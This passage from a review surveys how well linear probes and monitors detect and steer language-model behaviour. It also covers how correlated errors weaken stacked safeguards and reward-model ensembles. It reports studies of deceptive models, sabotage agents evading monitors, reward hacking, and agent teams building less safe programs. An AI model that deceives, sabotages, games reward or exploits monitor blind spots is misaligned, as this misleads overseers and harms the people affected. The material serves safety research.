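This procedure uses only activations and labels, not the model's answers or what later layers do with the activation. For example, a probe might detect perfectly whether a user typed in capitals even if the model answers the same way regardless. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

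A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to memorize. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* as a check. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and counted only how much more accurate the original probe was than this control. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found a related problem when methods that locate where a model stores a fact did not predict where editing the fact would succeed.

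### Three levels of evidence

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims about a probe. To state them in simplified form, let p be the true value of a property and f(z) = w·z + b be the probe's estimate.

1. **The property is readable on similar data.** On new examples from the same source, f(z) is close to p.
2. **The property is readable after a counterfactual change.** Researchers change the input so that the property becomes p′, then run the model again to get a new activation z′. Without any retraining, f(z′) is close to p′.
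3. **The model uses the property, and the probe's direction controls it.** Researchers leave the input alone and replace z with z + (p′ − p) × w/‖w‖². The model then behaves as it would on the changed input.

The change in the third test always raises the probe's estimate by exactly p′ − p, but it may or may not change the behavior.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The property was the share of the task's time remaining. A probe at the first layer explained 95% of the variation on data similar to its training data. But when they changed the instruction to name an apple instead of a pear, the probe's estimates hardly changed, so it apparently relied on the images rather than the instruction. They then trained another probe, at layer 10, on examples that included swapped instructions. Its estimates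 did change with the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary data.

For the third test, they pushed the first layer's activation toward a later point in the task. Probes at later layers showed no progress, and the robot's actions didn't come close to those from later in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that the model's representation of progress can be read but not steered. However, they steered only at the first layer, in five demonstrations, while the probe that passed the second test came from layer 10.

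A failure on the third test is also ambiguous. The model may not use the property at all, or it may use it through a different direction.

### A perfect probe that can't steer

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. The model answers "true" whenever x + y is positive, but a probe computes x − y.

| Statement | x | y | Probe (x − y) | Model (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 |
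| True | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| False | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.4 |
| False | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1 | −1.6 |

The probe and the model both classify all four statements correctly. We can think of y as writing style, which also affects x. Subtracting y cancels this effect, so training favors x − y.

To make the first false statement look true, we raise its probe score from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to x and subtracting 1 from y. The activation becomes (0.3, −0.7), and the probe now gives the same score as for a true statement. But x + y stays at −0.4 however far we push in this direction, so the model still answers "false".

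The difference in means does better. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Adding it to the activation of either false statement gives exactly the activation of a true one, and the model's answer changes.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions,

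(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. The direction cancels most of that variation when λ is small, as x − y does in the example, and is almost the same as the difference in means when λ is large. If λ equals the average variance per dimension, the direction in the example is (2, −1), and a push along it has 45% of the effect of an equally long push along the difference in means.

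Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on everything, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Detection was best near the middle setting, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the direction at that setting moved the model toward truthful answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were.

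Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probes steered about as well as the difference in means, and some intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

This is a better test of whether accuracy predicts control than a comparison between different models, because the model and concept stay the same while the direction changes. The test doesn't cover every kind of probe, since all the directions came from the formula and none from ordinary logistic regression. But in *AxBench*, a separately trained linear probe was also among the best at detection and the worst at steering.

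### Choosing a layer

Developers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, audio and images. Their probes transferred best from audio and images to text at the last of the model's 28 layers. When they steered toward joy at that layer, the average probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the output rose by only 0.02, the same as with a random direction.

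Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55, which the researchers describe as a roughly 26-fold gap, but that gap compares one layer with four. Steering at one of the earlier layers alone raised it by 0.15, and with only 30 prompts the confidence interval just included zero.

The last layer is good for reading and bad for steering, plausibly because it contains the results of all the earlier computation but no later layer remains to act on a change. Steering too early can also fail, because the effect can fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering with a probe's weights at one layer faded within a few layers, while steering at a range of layers affected the output.

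In some cases, probe accuracy does help to choose a layer. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, worked with speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They pushed activations from a group with more errors toward a group with fewer, one layer at a time, and recorded the best reduction in errors at each layer. They report these Spearman correlations between a layer's probe accuracy and that reduction:

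| Model and speaker label | Steering direction | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | Difference in means | 0.004 |
| Whisper, sex or gender | Probe weights | −0.29 (not significant) |
| HuBERT, age, second dataset | Probe weights | 0.51 |
| HuBERT, age, first dataset | Difference in means | 0.64 |

In the last row, the most accurate probe was at layer 13 and steering worked best at layer 12, so the probe would have saved a lot of searching for the best steering layer. In the first row, the most accurate probe was at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. A developer would have to run the steering experiments to find out which case applied.

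Even an almost complete change in a probe's reading could fail to improve performance. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, the researchers used a probe's weights to push recordings of male speakers toward the female class. The share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.87%, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the push no longer visibly affected the probe's reading. The largest improvement in the follow-up tests was 0.68 percentage points, and in that case the share classified as the target class rose only to 47%.

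### Errors that a probe detects but steering doesn't fix

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct "overthinking" errors in medical question answering. In these cases, Llama 3.1 8B usually gets the question right but reaches a wrong answer in one long piece of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, which is weak because always guessing the more common type would have scored 66.7%.

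Liu then tried 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 questions, using probe weights, differences in means and combinations of several directions or layers. None reliably improved accuracy. In three settings that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, but the corrections didn't reliably outnumber the new mistakes. Across questions, the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

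That correlation alone is not strong evidence against using probes for steering, since a weak probe and such unstable answers would keep it low regardless. Liu also tried a better probe, which distinguished correct answers from overthinking with 81.5% accuracy. Steering with it raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance, but steering twice as strongly lowered it by 3.8 points. A small neural network that adjusted each activation differently raised it by 2.8 points. So the activations probably contain something useful for correction, but adding one fixed direction to all of them doesn't use it.

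Reading was more useful than steering here. A different probe estimated whether each answer was correct. When the system answered only the 60% of test questions on which this probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) shows how a probe can appear to predict behavior because both its readings and the behavior vary with features of the prompts. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B gambling and investment scenarios in which an earlier gain or loss was either settled or still on paper. People tend to take different risks in the two cases. A direction in the model's activations distinguished settled from paper outcomes, and the model's bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the reading along that direction. After the researchers accounted for features of the prompts such as the topic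 and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs.

They also compared matched prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled. The difference in the reading had a correlation of only 0.072 with the difference in the bet, and 0.001 with the difference in the model's stated appetite for risk. Steering in either direction raised the average bet slightly, and the median change was zero.

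### Which parts of a truth direction matter

Some parts of a probe's direction can affect behavior more than others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction in Gemma 2 9B that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. When the prompt told the model to answer falsely, removing the direction from the activations changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction influenced behavior.

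The researchers then used an SAE to split the direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Each group in the table contains 16 features, so the "shared" group comes from longer lists.

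| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed its reading about three times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed half as many answers. Alignment with the probe doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a feature that is rarely active contributes little to the model's answer, even if it points in exactly the same direction as the probe.

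The changes also did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A researcher who counted only changed answers could easily mistake a general push toward "False" for control over truthfulness.

### Do better probes give more control?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) argue in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* that many probes fail to control behavior because they aren't accurate enough. They asked language models trivia questions and then objected to the answers. For questions where a model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, they computed the average difference between its activations just before the two kinds of reply. They measured how well the resulting direction predicted giving in on held-out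 questions, then removed it and counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Switches before | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, reducing capitulation by about a quarter. The weakest direction still predicted capitulation better than a control with shuffled labels, so statistical significance was not enough to show that a direction affected behavior. The researchers had set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 before collecting data, which makes it less likely that they chose the threshold to fit the results.

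This is still weak evidence that better probes give more control. The only three data points each come from a different model, so size or training could explain the difference. If AUROC were irrelevant and just one of the three directions worked, it would be the one with the highest AUROC a third of the time. The estimated effects also don't follow the order of the AUROCs, since the direction with the middle AUROC did worse than the one with the lowest. The two Qwen results differ by only 2.7 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers could have added a fourth point by testing a larger Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.720, but they postponed that test to stay within their budget.

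It also conflicts with the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker, in which the most accurate directions for truthfulness were usually weaker at steering. Both results could be right over different ranges of accuracy. If nobody can find a direction that predicts a behavior much better than chance, there may be no single direction to steer with. Once a direction predicts a property well, further gains in accuracy can come from cancelling irrelevant variation, which helps detection but not steering.

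*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a readability score can predict control, though the score doesn't come from a trained probe. Billa passed activations from intermediate layers directly to the model's output layer, which normally turns the final activation into next-token probabilities, and scored how often the correct token ranked first. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the highest score at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

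This score has an advantage over probe accuracy because it uses the same weights the model uses to produce its answer. But it can stay low even when other methods find the information. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover the next item in sequences such as weekdays with 91% accuracy at layer 5, but the output layer couldn't do so until much later. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

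The high correlation comes from a favorable setting. The tests used single-token answers, and the goal of steering was to make a particular token more likely, which is close to what the score measures. In a less uniform set of concepts, with varying numbers of answers and prompt formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The score may be less helpful for a behavior such as honesty, which doesn't correspond to a single token.

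### Rare events and false alarms

A probe that fails to steer behavior may still be worth using as a monitor, because a monitor doesn't have to control behavior. But the probe's accuracy on a test set can be very misleading about how many of its alarms will be real.

Suppose a probe detects 99% of bad requests and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is bad, a million requests contain 100 bad ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The probe catches 99 of the bad requests and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

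99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless requests, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be real. Its AUROC would be about 0.99 in both cases because AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad requests are.

A developer who blocked every flagged request would block about 100 harmless ones for each bad one. If the same probe were used as a first filter, it would pass only about 1% of the traffic to a slower and more accurate monitor. Without a second monitor, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. Even if a test produced no false alarms, it would need about 30,000 harmless examples to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

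*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehoods on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents try to sabotage a task without being noticed. At a fixed false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. The largest gap for any agent was 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes and monitors were closer on AUROC, but AUROC is less informative here because it also counts performance at false alarm rates that nobody would accept in practice. Picking the best of several probes for each agent probably makes the lead look somewhat larger than a developer should expect from a probe chosen in advance.

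The robot probe from Bhardwaj and colleagues also worked as a monitor. Their detector compared the probe's estimate of progress with the time elapsed and raised an alarm when progress stalled. It was competitive with existing methods, even though the first-layer probe it used didn't respond to the instruction and couldn't be used to steer the robot. The camera images were apparently enough to detect the kind of failure tested.

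Another option is to use a probe to decide when to steer, and to steer with a different direction. Sadeghi and Becker had their three models answer obscure factual questions and steered them toward saying that they didn't know. They focused on errors where the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer. Steering only on questions flagged by a probe turned 17% to 29% of these errors into statements that the model didn't know. Steering on every question, at a strength that lost just as many correct answers, did so for 12% to 25%.

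### Deception probes in new contexts

Probes for deception have transferred very well to some new contexts and badly to others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data. It also cites two 2026 studies in which probes scored below chance. Taufeeque and colleagues found an average of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that did not train against the probe, and Natarajan and colleagues report 0.374 for prompted deception.

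Jayabahu's own experiment, published in September 2026, shows that a probe's training labels can produce a result below chance. Such a result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

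Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every one of them, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same. The labels would be identical for a probe of the truth and a probe of the expected answer, so training can't distinguish the two. In conversations with rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth. The same scores therefore satisfy

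AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals over three training runs, which means it separated the classes almost perfectly but in the wrong order. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable, but the first probe was detecting something closer to the expected answer.

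The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. A larger limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe might be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In one instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both contexts was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version.

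A probe can score well on familiar data and still fail on other data. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under the same prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probe with the lower score had been trained under the version of the prompt being tested, and the other under a different version. Retraining a probe for each new setting can therefore make the model appear to have changed when only the probe has.

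Some probes keep working in new contexts. Smith and colleagues' linear probe for harmful intent, trained on both harmful and harmless requests, remained almost perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks. In Jayabahu's experiments, two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the true bit was. Probes trained only on allies still did well on rivals in both models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The most direct protection is to train and test the probe on examples where the possible explanations predict different results, such as honest and deceptive conversations about the same facts. A developer can stage these conversations by instructing a model to lie, but labelled examples of a model deceiving of its own accord may not exist until someone has caught one doing it.

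## Parts that pass alone and fail together

A developer who doesn't fully trust a probe can add a second check, such as a language model that reads the same conversations. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same cases, and testing each one separately can't show that.

### Two checks that each miss 10%

Suppose each check misses 10% of bad requests, and the system blocks a request if either check flags it. A bad request then gets through only if both checks miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad requests. If they miss exactly the same requests, it happens to 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, if each check misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ,

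share missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of bad requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of bad requests get past both. That rate would be 1% if the misses were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated, so the correlation removes half the benefit of independence. With a negative correlation of about −0.11, no bad request gets past both checks.

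The separate scores do limit the miss rate of two checks used together, which can't be higher than the better check's rate alone. But false alarms can add up. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair may flag up to 2%.

With more safeguards, the chance that all of them fail together depends more heavily on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

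With three or more checks, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how many bad requests get past all of them. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad requests, and any two of them both miss 1%, as independent checks would. All three might miss the same 1%, or no bad request might get past all three.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models on 330 math problems and found that they all failed together more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared failures.

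A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

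Improving each model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble of reward models averages several scores for the same answer, in the hope that the models' errors cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models came from five pretraining runs, which differed only in random seed, and five fine-tuning runs for each.

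The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Averaging the scores of five reward models made use of this disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, the summaries a single model chose beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members didn't. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the other models' errors.

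Even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent overoptimization. When the researchers trained a chat assistant with one, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. A summarizer's outputs doubled in length. The individual reward models rewarded the same patterns, so averaging their scores didn't help.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the value of an ensemble as a number of independent evaluators. If J evaluators make errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

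J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent evaluators. In their tests, four evaluators were worth only about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned evaluator, and noise in that evaluator looks like an error shared by all the others. The judge panels discussed earlier have a similar ceiling.

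They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every evaluator overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is right.

In an experiment with five evaluators, combining them into an ensemble gave a small gain. The ensemble chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems and picked a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single evaluator did on average. The 32 answers included a correct one for 36.7% of the problems, which was the highest score possible.

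In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math with four evaluators. The reward was the average log-probability the evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, as had happened with one evaluator. The model had learned stock phrases that got high scores from most of the evaluators. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

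### Teams of agents

An agent may also behave differently in a group than it does alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams were better than single agents at reaching business goals but worse at complying with ethical guidelines. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using two software tasks, ten consulting tasks and five of Anthropic's Claude models.

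In one software task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and an untreated case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide which goal to favor. A second program recommended news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

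In the basic team, a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and assigned each to a different coder. The table shows, in percentage points, how much safer the single agent's program was than the team's, and how much the most reliable remedy raised the team's score. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

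| Model | Sepsis: single agent's lead | Sepsis: gain from remedy | News: single agent's lead | News: gain from remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. A developer couldn't have predicted a team's behavior from the single agent's score, or even from the size of the gap on the other task.

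Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the gap is explained by *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a problem for others to deal with. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, accounting for these three behaviors reduced the average gap from 24.1 points to 3.9, or by 84%. In the news task, it reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, or by 16%, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84% may not be entirely causal, because the researchers chose how to organize the agents but only observed these behaviors.

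In the remedy shown in the table, the manager writes a safety specification for everyone, and one coder becomes the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. With the remedy, Mythos Preview's team caught more sepsis cases than the single agent did, but its program wasn't necessarily better, since catching more cases generally meant treating more patients at a higher cost.

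The consulting tasks gave a similar result for Opus 4.1. Its teams wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead closed the gap. Most other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams all worked toward the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each serve a different user but share a limited resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

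| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

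The clinic figures are for cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every user's request, but missing information doesn't explain everything. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's team failed to book properly in those clinic cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

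Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the meal and trip setting, agents often placed the order too early. Someone sent the request to the ordering agent at least 94% of the time, but that agent saw it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of the runs it had previously failed. It did so in 45.5% when they repeated the runs without the block, so part of the apparent recovery was chance.

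### Cheap tests of the combination

Tests of single agents can still help explain a team's failure. Opus 5 got 64% of the possible value from the computing budget as a coordinator, while its team got 30%, so the team's result wasn't due to a lack of basic ability. But unlike a pair of fixed checks where either can block a request, a team can do worse than its members by any amount.

Each of these failures has a fairly cheap test that would probably have caught it:

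| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Two checks miss the same requests | Run both on the same 200 bad requests. Independent checks that each miss 10% would both miss about two, while a correlation of 0.5 would mean about 11. |
| A vote does worse than its best member | Grade all the models on one set of questions and calculate the vote's score. |
| An ensemble rewards lists or length | Compare the format and length of its favorite answers with those of a random sample. |
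| A policy convinces every evaluator of wrong answers | Regularly check a few of the policy's new answers against known solutions. |
| A team builds an unsafe program | Run the finished program on labelled data. |
| Agents in a large group do nothing | Run the group once at its full size and count how many agents act. |
| An agent orders before reading its messages | Send a request just before checkout and see whether the order includes it. |

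The first two tests require no new training, and a developer can often reuse answers from the separate tests. Running a group of agents takes much more compute. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* with Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. A mismatch between a reward model's lineage and the policy's is also hard to test for with little compute, since it may show up only in a training run.

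Comparing two checks can't reveal a mistake that affects both in the same way. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite data pipeline in which two checks used the same table of constants. Errors in the table affected both checks identically, so nobody found them until someone went back to the definitions published with the original data.

### When combining parts works better than expected

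Redundancy can still be useful when failures are shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. This time coding agents wrote it, and 48 versions passed all 200 screening tests. On 429 of a million further tests, at least two versions failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

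Even so, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recommends reporting a vote's gain as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. For these failure counts, that fraction is about two thirds.

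Some teams of agents also outperformed the coordinator once they had better instructions. With a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight used the computing budget better than the coordinator did. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, while its coordinator's was 84.3%. The coordinator didn't have these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent with equally good instructions.

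## When scoring the part is enough

A component metric can replace a test of the assembled system if both would lead to the same decision. Four conditions make that likely:

1. The metric has predicted the outcome across several complete systems.
2. Those systems resemble the one at hand in policy, data and training method.
3. The team uses the metric to choose among a few candidates, and nobody has optimized hard against it.
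4. Researchers have changed the component on purpose, with everything else fixed, and the outcome changed as the metric predicted.

Using RewardBench 2 to choose a reward model for best-of-16 sampling comes close to meeting all four conditions. Its scores predicted best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, and a team with a similar 8-billion-parameter language model would use it in much the same setting. The team would compare only a handful of reward models. When Malik and colleagues flipped training labels, both the benchmark scores and the best-of-16 results got worse.

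Other uses fail at least one condition. Researchers improved the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders over eight designs, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on these autoencoders did not improve significantly. Reconstruction scores had no record of predicting probe performance. RewardBench 2 scores did have a record of predicting best-of-n performance, but the benchmark's three top reward models did poorly when used for PPO training instead.

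Optimization can undermine a metric through selection among models or through training a policy against the component, as in the judge experiments by Liu and colleagues. Picking the best of five reward models is weak selection, since the highest of five normal draws is on average only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. But if many developers have already tried many training recipes and published whichever scored best, the team is choosing among models that were already heavily selected on the benchmark. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the second, though some of that drop comes from the harder format rather than from tuning to the first benchmark.

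Without an intervention, a metric and an outcome can move together because something else affects both. Walsh and Barkett found a link between Gemma's activations and its bets, but it mostly disappeared once they accounted for the prompts. Wang and colleagues set a better example with their reward model edits, because they made the changes themselves and forecast the effects.

### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

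A good outcome usually requires several properties at once. Suppose a reward model must rank answers well, spread its scores widely enough for the policy to learn, and have no flaw that the policy can exploit. If 70% of candidates have each property, independently of the others, then 34% have all three. Failing the ranking test lowers a candidate's chance of success from 34% to zero, while passing raises it only to 49%, because the candidate still needs the other two properties.

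The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues fit this pattern, since very low benchmark scores went with bad policies but higher scores didn't identify the best ones. Similarly, a monitor that misses half of the known attacks in a test will probably miss them in use too, but one that catches them all may still miss attacks nobody has thought of.

Scoring the part works only when the test measures something the outcome requires. In the human vote experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, worse than chance. The policy trained with it still finished third of nine. The training prompts came mostly from ordinary chats, so a weakness in coding probably did little damage. A team that rejected this reward model for its coding score would have lost one of the better candidates.

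### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem formally since the 1980s. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumor size, which changes sooner. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined when this is valid. In the definition that *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Prentice's criteria are usually given as four:

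- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't help to predict the outcome. In symbols, P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The last criterion is the most demanding, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. If reward model accuracy met this criterion, two models with equal accuracy would always produce equally good policies, regardless of their lineage or how they spread their scores. The experiments on lineage and reward variance show that this is false.

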